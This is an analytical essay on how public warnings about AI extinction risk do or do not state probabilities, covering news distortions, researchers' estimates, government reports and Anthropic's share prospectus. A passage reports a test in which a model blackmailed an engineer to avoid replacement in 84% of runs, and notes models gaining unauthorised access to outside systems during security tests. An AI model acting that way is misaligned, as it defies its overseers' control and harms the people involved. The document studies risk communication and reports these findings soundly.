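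Coxon then gave a probability on TMZ's live show on 11 September. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reported that he believed there would be a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies did not get things in check. This is TMZ's paraphrase, so his exact words may have been looser. The article counts as a separate document because it adds a probability and a condition to the original warning.

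| Date | Speaker and place | Figure or wording | Horizon | Volunteered? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon, X | "could kill us all" | End of the decade | Yes | Verbal, extinction |
| 8 September | Hubinger, X | Over 10% | Ten years | Yes | Numerical bound, extinction |
| 8 September | Marks, X | "could cause human extinction" | "next few years" | Yes | Verbal, extinction |
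| 9 September | Christiano, forum post | 4% and 15% | One year and three years | Yes | Own estimate, comparable |
| 9 September | Hinton, BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Unclear | No | Repeats an earlier estimate |
| 11 September | Coxon, TMZ Live | 10%, if companies do not change | Ten years | No | Own estimate (from a paraphrase), extinction |

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". This is within the range he had been giving for years, so it does not count as new. But the case is hard to judge because he may have meant 10% within Hubinger's ten years, which would mean he had become more worried. His earlier estimate of 10% to 20% over 30 years implies only about 3% to 7% for the first ten, if the risk is steady.

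Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. It attributed the difference in September 2026 to the post's reach and the political climate. Coxon's thread spread widely without giving a number, but Hubinger's number helped to spread the story. By the time Zeteo copied the posts, 40.2 million people had viewed Hubinger's reply and 24.1 million had viewed the post it answered. Coxon's opening post, which announced the resignation, reached far more people than either.

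### How news coverage changed the estimate

Hubinger's sentence specified an event, a time frame and whose belief it was. Within two days, journalists had altered it in several ways, either attributing the belief to someone else or changing the time frame.

| Report | What it stated or implied | What the people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Coxon warned of a 10% chance by 2030 | Hubinger gave over 10% within a decade |
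| Williamson | A researcher warned that AI could kill us all "within a decade" | Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" |
| HotHardware | A safety researcher quit and gave a date of 2036 | Coxon, who trained models, quit; Hubinger gave the ten years |
| Briefly | Hubinger was a former employee | He still worked at Anthropic |
| PBS NewsHour | "We think" the chance is over 10% | Hubinger wrote "I personally think" |

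The most serious error is in the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It combines the probability from Hubinger's post with the deadline from Coxon's, creating a forecast that neither man had made. The body of the article correctly credits the estimate to Hubinger and gives his horizon. A coder working from headlines would wrongly record Coxon as having given a number on 8 September, and would also record the wrong horizon.

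A 10% risk is much more alarming over a shorter period. A steady risk that totals 10% over ten years comes to about 4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full decade if it continued at the same rate. The risk in Chen's headline is therefore roughly double Hubinger's minimum. Coxon did adopt a 10% figure the next day, but it covered ten years, so the headline remained wrong.

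Williamson's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* and HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* err in the opposite direction by replacing Coxon's deadline with a later one, and neither title includes a probability. Briefly's *Shut It Down* gives the right probability and time horizon but wrongly says Hubinger had left the company, so an unusual admission by a serving manager reads as a complaint by a former one.

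A PBS NewsHour reporter who had interviewed Coxon changed Hubinger's "I" to "we", describing one of Anthropic's top scientists as saying "we think" there is more than a 10% chance. Hubinger had written "we" about the possibility and "I" about the probability. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* kept the distinction and stressed that the figure was personal, not an official Anthropic estimate. TechSpot (2026) misattributed to Coxon a remark by Marks about senior employees being more concerned.

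A subtler problem is comparing an accurate figure with one that measures something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of humanity losing control of advanced AI, with results as bad as extinction, at 10%. The survey question set no deadline, so someone who agreed with the typical respondent could easily put the chance within ten years at 3%, far below Hubinger's minimum.

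### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, on 9 September 2026. News reports quoted his view that there was now a "meaningful risk" of AI causing a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had published a list of percentages three years earlier, but anyone who read only the news reports would conclude that he had stopped giving numbers.

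In a footnote to the words "meaningful risk" in his post, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Neither Semafor nor Axios reported these figures, although both quoted his warning that "most people could die". A footnote is probably no more effective than the hover-over numbers that made little difference in experiments by Wintle and colleagues.

In his April 2023 post, Christiano separated outcomes that people often combine under p(doom).

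| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but AI that they build later does | 7% |
| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Any irreversible damage to humanity's future | 46% |

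Depending on what someone means by doom, his answer in 2023 could have been 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The 46% is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. He counted deaths and irreversible damage only if they occurred within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 11% is half of the 22%, so he thought an AI takeover was as likely as not to leave most people alive. None of the figures is a probability of literal extinction. He wrote the list partly because people had misunderstood some numbers he gave on a podcast. A month earlier, Alexander had listed him at 10% to 20%.

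He also warned readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. In a comment below the post, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected.

The closest match to Christiano's 2026 estimate of 15% is his earlier 22% for an AI takeover, as both concern a permanent loss of control. The 15% covers only three years, while the 22% had no calendar deadline. If he still put the total at 22%, he would have to think that about two-thirds of the danger (15 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.68) falls before September 2029. He does think superintelligence could come very soon, but he also wrote that fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. It seems more likely that his total has risen, perhaps by a lot.

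The two new figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the second and third years have to average nearly 6% each:

1 − 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.15

A phrase such as "meaningful risk" could not have conveyed this. Christiano gave nearly the same caveat as in 2023, saying the figures were meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is and were not the output of a model. He still stated numbers much as before, but in a less visible place.

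### The same person in different formats

Hubinger gave a number on 8 September and Marks did not. They may hold different beliefs, one may be more comfortable with probabilities, or one may have thought harder about how journalists would use the post. Comparing different people cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the format. Comparing one person's statements in different formats removes most differences in temperament and, if the statements are close in time, most differences in belief.

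| Person | Statement without a number | Statement with a number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2023 joint statement | Interview with Australia's ABC | About six weeks |
| Amodei | Prepared Senate testimony, July 2023 | Podcast, October 2023 | About ten weeks |
| Hinton | Nobel banquet speech, December 2024 | BBC radio interview | 17 days |
| Amodei | Essay, January 2026 | Axios event, September 2025 | Four months |
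| Christiano | Quotation in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement | His own post | Same day |

At the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, Hinton told the guests that we have "no idea whether we can stay in control" of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves. On 27 December, a BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and he replied that it was 10% to 20%. He had probably already formed that estimate when he spoke at the banquet.

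Christiano's two statements allow an even closer comparison. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and said he was excited to help. That quotation mentions neither catastrophe nor probability and would not count as a warning by itself. His own post on the same subject mentioned both.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, is the most informative of the texts without a number. He describes AI that is intelligent, able to act by itself and hard to control as "a recipe for existential danger", but adds that "our odds are good" if people act decisively. The essay's place in the verbal category is provisional because its notes may contain a figure. A short joint statement may omit a probability for lack of space or because the signatories disagree, but Amodei wrote this essay alone, and it runs to roughly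 20,000 words. He had also given 25% in public four months earlier. A reader could take "our odds are good" to mean a 75% chance of success, which would match that figure, but could also take it to mean 95%.

In four of the five pairs, the speaker gave the number after an interviewer's question, and nobody had asked for a probability in the other statement. The apparent effect of the format could therefore be an effect of the question. In the fifth pair, Christiano gave the figures in his post unprompted.

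The table also covers only people who stated a number in one place and left it out in another. It excludes people who always give a number and people who never do, who seem to include Altman. The five pairs therefore don't show how often people do this, but they do mean that a warning without a number is poor evidence that its author has none in mind. Most of the 2023 signatories quoted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had also given a probability elsewhere.

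### Testimony to legislators

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line from Altman's 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". That answer is too vague to meet the inclusion rules. Nobody at the hearing got him to say whether he still held the view in his blog post or how likely he thought the outcome was.

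Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. In his prepared testimony, Amodei divided the dangers into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and concentrated on the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. He gave no overall probability of catastrophe. Bengio had given his figure of about 20% to Australia's ABC earlier that month.

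In September 2023 Musk attended the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, private meetings at which senators questioned executives, researchers and campaigners. He told reporters afterwards that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but "above zero".

At the forum on 6 December 2023, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", senators reportedly asked the participants for their p(doom). If so, this was a rare official occasion on which legislators asked for the number directly. The meeting was closed and the Senate published the participants' prepared statements but no transcript, so the public cannot check the answers and the count excludes them. If included, they would be tagged as solicited estimates. People who answer in turn may also adjust their figures to those they have just heard.

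In the prepared statements and the reported question, as in the interviews and essays, speakers give probabilities mainly when somebody asks. Senators had another chance to ask in September 2026, when Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" in the week after Coxon's post.

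## Official reports and company documents

None of the seven institutional warnings in the table below gives the institution's own probability of catastrophe. The only one that includes any probability is a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy. Its figures come from people who worked in AI laboratories. The table also lists the Bletchley Declaration, which does not meet the inclusion rules.

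| Date | Document | Words or figure | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team | "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | Verbal, extinction |
| October 2023 | UK government discussion paper on frontier AI, with annexes | Loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" | Verbal, comparable |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Fails the rules |
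| March 2024 | Gladstone AI's report for the US State Department | 4% to 20% | Borrowed estimate, comparable |
| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | Experts' views on loss of control run from "implausible" to "likely" | Verbal, comparable (provisional) |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind's paper on the safety of human-level AI | Risks that "permanently destroy humanity" | Verbal, extinction (provisional) |
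| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control | Verbal, comparable (provisional) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's share prospectus | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Verbal, comparable (provisional) |

The four documents marked "provisional" are each well over a hundred pages long. If any of them contains a survey result in its body or notes, it would count as a borrowed estimate.

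### What governments could agree on

The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration. In a press release, the UK government said they agreed that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse of the most advanced AI or from "unintended issues of control". "Substantial" could describe the size of the harm or its likelihood, and "may" does not specify how likely the harm is.

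The strongest phrase in the declaration is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". That could describe harm that is neither permanent nor a threat to humanity as a whole, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed ten thousand people. The declaration therefore does not meet the inclusion rules, for much the same reason as the AI employees' statement on pacing. Counting it would add one more warning without an explicit probability.

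The governments also wrote that the capabilities of these systems are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They gave this as a cause of the danger, but it would be an equally good reason not to state a probability.

The UK government had published a discussion paper about a week before the summit. According to the paper, the likelihood of losing control of AI "remains controversial", with many experts considering it very low and many others considering it a real possibility and fearing that the loss could be permanent. The paper gave no figure, and an annex by the Government Office for Science may explain why. The office wrote that AI's development is so hard to predict that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat.

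Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They agreed that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but differed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because the result would be so severe.

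Disagreement explains why the panel did not publish a single probability, but it could still have shown the range in a table of the experts' separate answers. Müller and Bostrom had at least printed the average for each group in their survey. Readers cannot tell whether "modest" means 1% or 20%, or how many of the experts held each view. Bengio had already given his own figure of about 20%, but as chair he was writing on behalf of people who disagreed with him, so his figure could hardly have represented theirs.

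The second edition, from February 2026, keeps the definition and again reports disagreement about likelihood. Its experts still judged that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control, but noted that the systems were getting better at relevant abilities, such as working without supervision. These findings indicate the direction of the risk but not its size.

### The Gladstone report

Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 people in government, industry and research for a report to the State Department. It concluded that the most advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The department paid for the work, but according to a notice in the report, the views are not those of the US government. If the report is therefore counted as research instead, the remaining institutional warnings contain no probabilities.

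The authors also privately asked some laboratory staff for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to CNN. The authors described the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

These count as borrowed estimates because Gladstone relayed them without adopting them, and they are tagged as solicited because Gladstone asked the question. It is less clear whether they concern the right kind of catastrophe. Releasing a model for anyone to download is irreversible and has worldwide effects, so a respondent who took the question very literally could have given a high figure for an event that harmed almost nobody. The estimates are coded as "comparable" because the interviews were about catastrophic danger. Under a stricter reading, the report would count as a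 verbal warning.

The laboratory staff's estimates cover only one year. Hubinger's bound of 10% over ten years equals a steady risk of about 1% a year, so the staff's figures are roughly 4 to 19 times higher. They may have had milder events in mind.

Their deadline has also passed, which is rare for estimates of this kind. Nothing that most people would call a global and irreversible AI incident happened in 2024. Someone who had said 4% thought this outcome had a 96% chance, and someone who had said 20% thought it had an 80% chance. The evidence therefore favours the first person by a ratio of

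0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2

A reader who was equally confident in the two forecasts at the start of the year should have favoured the lower one by about 55% to 45% at the end. One uneventful year is weak evidence, but readers can't make even this limited comparison between the verbal warnings from the same period.

### Test rates, thresholds and "very low"

AI companies publish many percentages about dangerous behaviour, most of them test results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a developer's report on a model and its test results. In one test, the model was asked to act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new AI as sharing its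 values.

The testers had deliberately left the model few other options, so the 84% is a frequency within one contrived situation. The probability that such behaviour ends in catastrophe has two more factors:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(situation arises) × P(model acts | situation) × P(catastrophe | model acts)

The test measures only the middle factor. Halving it to 42% would halve the total, but reasonable people could disagree about the other two factors a thousandfold or more. The coder therefore ignores even alarming test rates.

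The companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for adding safeguards without stating how likely serious harm is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. Companies can apply these thresholds without estimating the chance of harm, because the thresholds depend on what a model can do.

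In an October 2025 report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by those models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The phrase was not tied to a numerical scale. A reader could call either a 1% risk or a one-in-100,000 risk "very low", but if the catastrophe were extinction, the first would mean an expected 80 million deaths and the second 80,000.

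The count excludes this report because it was written to justify using the models, so it reassures more than it warns. The company has since published more risk reports, including one in August 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current. A low rating for existing models doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate, which is mostly about later systems.

Two companies' texts qualify as warnings. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to control AI much more intelligent than people, and wrote that such AI could lead to human disempowerment or extinction. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but did not state a probability for either outcome. In an April 2025 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind named risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm, and left it to society to decide which lesser harms are severe.

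*The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven developers in summer 2025 for their planning against existential risk. The highest grade was Anthropic's D. These grades measure how well each company has prepared, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that the risk is high.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must include a section on "risk factors", which SEC rules define as the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The cover directs buyers to the risk factors, which begin on page 26.

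The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. Reuters had seen a draft a month earlier, and its story, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), reported that risk factors filled 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%. But Anthropic's pages also cover computing contracts, the loss of key staff, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

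ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the filing's central sentence in full. Anthropic writes that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers, regulators and others, have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems "could", without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that this applies particularly if people misuse the systems or give them a high degree of autonomy.

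Taken literally, that statement only reports what people have said. It would be true even if everyone at Anthropic thought the concerns were mistaken. The concerns themselves are also hedged, because the systems only "could" pose "risks", and there is a further condition about safeguards.

The warning is coded as verbal and tagged "comparable". Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, is narrower than the text, which refers to existential risk, because an existential catastrophe can also leave people alive.

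The journalists and Mowshowitz disagreed about how strong the warning in Anthropic's prospectus was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors the wildest in history and thought no other company in modern times had gone so far. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills was comparing the prospectus with other companies' and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic believe.

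### Why prospectuses use "could"

US securities law requires companies to consider a risk's probability when deciding whether to disclose it, but not to state that probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material, meaning important enough to disclose, depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. The magnitude of extinction is so large that even a small probability might make it material. A company that includes the risk in its prospectus must explain how it would affect the business, but "could adversely affect our business" is enough.

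A number would also expose the company to lawsuits, and it would give plaintiffs much more to attack than a sentence saying that something "could" happen. Buyers can sue over false or misleading claims in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave forecasts legal protection in 1995, but excluded those made in initial public offerings. If Anthropic had printed 10%, a shareholder could later ask what the figure was based on, who in the company disagreed and why the board had approved it.

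A company takes a legal risk when it says an event "could" happen after it already has. In 2021, a US appeals court revived a suit by shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, who argued that the company kept describing privacy failures as a possibility after discovering one. This helps to explain why Anthropic states past incidents as fact but describes existential risks in the conditional. According to Mills, the company states that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail.

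Anthropic also gives no probabilities for ordinary business risks, even though its managers must have a much better idea of those than of the chance of extinction. For example, Ortutay quotes it as writing that if it directs its computing power badly, it "may be unable to train models that remain competitive", with no probability attached. Prospectuses rarely put a probability on any risk factor, so the lack of one for extinction is weak evidence of how Anthropic views that risk in particular.

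Nolan quotes a passage from the filing in which Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company did not give the probability of such an incident, which an insurer would need, along with its size, to set a premium.

### The company and its staff

The State of AI, a website that discussed the filing before it appeared, pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, which does not fit a danger that kills the investors. If a 10% risk over ten years threatened only the value of the shares, a buyer might ask for about one extra percentage point of return a year. But no return can make up for an event that kills the buyer and leaves the money worth nothing to anyone. According to the site, competent securities lawyers could argue either that extinction is the most material risk factor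 ever filed or that it is a category error.

It also predicted trouble if Anthropic played down the danger, because Hubinger, the head of its alignment research, was on record with an estimate of more than 10%. He had given that estimate seven weeks before the filing. The prospectus does not contradict him, but an investor who read only the prospectus would learn that there were concerns inside the company, but not that one of its senior scientists put the danger above 10%. Even if the prospectus had reported Hubinger's figure, it would have been his estimate and not Anthropic's.

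City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported remarks by Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks alongside Anthropic's defence of its safety work. Marks gave no number, so the contrast is more between Anthropic and Hubinger than between Anthropic and its staff in general. Nolan compared the prospectus with Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. That comparison is in one way more striking, because Amodei is the chief executive and his name is on the cover of the S-1.

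Amodei had also left probabilities out of the main argument of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), though he gave other numbers. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he expressed the likelihood only as "my worry". He also argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, without estimating the risk before or after. The institutional count excludes the essay because he published it on his own site under his own name, though in it he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators.

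In September, Semafor tried to anticipate how lawyers would handle these risks in a filing. The parody risk factors in its *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) include a company that "continues to assess the likelihood of the end of the world" but never reports the result. The passages that journalists quoted from the real filing do not mention even an assessment.

Anthropic revised its prospectus on 2 November with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the amendment contained third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The prospectus still counts as one entry, but a probability in the new text would change its category.

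### Rules that ask for an estimate

European regulators have come close to requiring AI developers to estimate numerical probabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models, and loss of control is one of four risks they must always consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

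But the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The code gives examples of each, including a risk score of "moderate", a table entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore meet the requirement with the kind of phrase that people in the climate and intelligence experiments interpreted in very different ways. The code is in use, but signing is voluntary, and signatories don't have to give a number.

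California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise the results. It does not require them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Even with such an estimate, readers would learn little about the danger to humanity, because the threshold is so far below extinction.

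The US Congress has asked for likelihoods more directly, though from the government and not from companies. A 2022 law ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences for each threat where feasible and credible. The RAND Corporation's resulting 2024 report covers AI along with threats such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes, but it does not give a simple ranking by probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reprints a RAND chart that compares threats using ovals whose size and position are only qualitative.

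In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligent system, the probability that they would lose control of it. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Physicists on that project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark's proposal has no legal force. The calculation would also be harder than the original one, because Compton's colleagues had equations for nuclear reactions in air and nobody has equivalent equations for the behaviour of a superintelligent machine.

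## Adding up the record by period and venue

The tally below covers 44 prominent warnings. In eleven of them, the speaker or writer gives their own probability estimate. The tally counts both of Carlsmith's entries and every other entry in the earlier tables that met the inclusion rules, except Hinton's repeated estimate on *Newsnight*. Each cell shows how many warnings include such an estimate, out of the total in that category.

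| Venue | 2014–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and research reports | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | None | 0 of 1 | 3 of 7 |
| Joint statements | 0 of 2 | None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 9 |
| Individuals | 0 of 2 | None | 5 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 21 |
| Official and company documents | None | None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| All venues | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 16 | 11 of 44 |
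| Share | 0% | 75% | 28% | 19% | 25% |

This version leaves out the best-known number of 2026, Hubinger's "over 10%", because it is a lower bound and not an estimate. The second version adds the three numerical bounds (Carlsmith's revision, Hinton's "more than 50%" and Hubinger's post) and the two estimates quoted from other people (Bostrom's survey and the laboratory staff's figures in the Gladstone report).

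| Venue | 2014–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and research reports | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | None | 0 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Joint statements | 0 of 2 | None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 9 |
| Individuals | 0 of 2 | None | 6 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 10 of 21 |
| Official and company documents | None | None | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| All venues | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 44 |
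| Share | 17% | 100% | 39% | 25% | 36% |

Adding bounds but not borrowed figures to the count gives 14 warnings (32%) whose authors state a probability of their own. By period, the counts are 0 of 6, 4 of 4, 6 of 18 (33%) and 4 of 16 (25%). The calculations below use this middle count.

The warnings differ far more clearly by venue than by period. Half of the books and individual statements (14 of 28) give the author's own probability, but none of the 16 joint statements and institutional documents do. If the 14 warnings with probabilities were randomly distributed among all 44, there would be only about a 1 in 2,900 chance that none would be joint or institutional. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because the texts are not independent, but the gap is still too wide to attribute to chance.

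### How a change of venue can look like a change of habit

The share for a whole period depends on how often each venue produces numbers and on how many warnings come from each venue:

overall share = sum over venues of (venue's fraction of all warnings × share of its warnings with a number)

The overall share of warnings that state an explicit probability can therefore fall even if the share within each venue stays the same or rises. This table illustrates the effect with invented figures.

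| Invented figures | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Joint statements | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Total | 5 of 12 (42%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Individuals give numbers more often in the second period and the rate for joint statements is unchanged. The total still drops by twelve percentage points, only because people organised eight more open letters. Applying the first period's mix of venues to the second period's rates removes this effect. Individuals made up ten twelfths of the first period's warnings, so the adjusted total is 0.60 × 10/12, or 50%, which is higher than the first period's total.

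All four warnings from 2020–2022 are long works, and the count includes no long works from 2023–2024. Because the two periods have no venue in common, no adjustment can separate a change in how often authors stated probabilities from a change in the kind of work they published. The 100% figure for 2020–2022 also comes from only three authors, one of whom counts twice.

The comparison between 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 is fairer. Individuals supplied 56% of the warnings in both periods, so the mix of venues explains almost none of the fall from 33% to 25%. The fall comes from individuals, who stated a probability in 6 of 10 warnings in the first period and 4 of 9 in the second. That change is very small. If those 19 warnings were split at random into groups of ten and nine, the group of ten would include at least six of the ten that stated a probability about 41% of the time.

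The individuals' row also combines answers to questions with statements that people volunteered. Answers made up seven of the ten statements from 2023–2024 and four of the nine from 2025–2026. The share of answers that included a number fell from 5 of 7 to 2 of 4, while the share of volunteered statements that included one rose from 1 of 3 to 2 of 5. If the proportion of answers had stayed the same, 47% of the later statements would have included a number instead of 44%, so the smaller proportion of answers explains only a little of the drop from 60%.

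### Why lists of p(doom) figures can't measure frequency

PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI companies from building more powerful systems, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that gives a percentage for each of the 22 individuals it names. Using the list to estimate how often people give numbers would therefore produce a rate of 100%.

PauseAI's list omits several people who warn about AI without giving a number. It includes six of the eight people who made the tally's individual statements before September 2026. The missing two are Altman and Hassabis, neither of whom gave a figure in those statements. Stuart Russell, who wrote a book about the danger and signed several of the letters, is also missing. The list does include Yann LeCun, a sceptic, with a figure that PauseAI describes as "less likely than an asteroid".

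PauseAI also defines doom broadly, as "very bad outcomes", with human extinction as one example. Its other examples are a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war caused by AI. People could recover from some of these. PauseAI acknowledges that the people it lists use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, taking it to refer typically to human extinction within the 21st century.

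The definition of the risk can matter as much as who gives the estimate. Beside the entry for a group of experienced forecasters, PauseAI notes that subject experts in the same study put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%, so the experts' place on the list would depend heavily on which answer the compiler used. The list also includes a 50% estimate from Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI. The full quotation on the website of If Anyone Builds It says this is for "an undefined time period", so it can't be compared with Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

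PauseAI mixes in everyday dangers to give readers a sense of scale. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%, sits between Dario Amodei and Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Ten pulls, with a spin of the cylinder before each, come to about 84%:

1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.84

But a trigger pull takes a second, the shark attack entry gives a yearly risk, and many of the p(doom) figures don't specify a period.

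AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, keeps a more careful collection. It records each estimate's year and source and describes the event. These details show how one person can hold several figures without contradiction, which a list of names and percentages would hide. The collection lists Toby Ord at 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and at 20% for humanity losing control of the future if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. If both estimates describe roughly the same disaster, and it can only happen after people create such an intelligence, they imply that Ord gives its creation this century about a 50% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.20).

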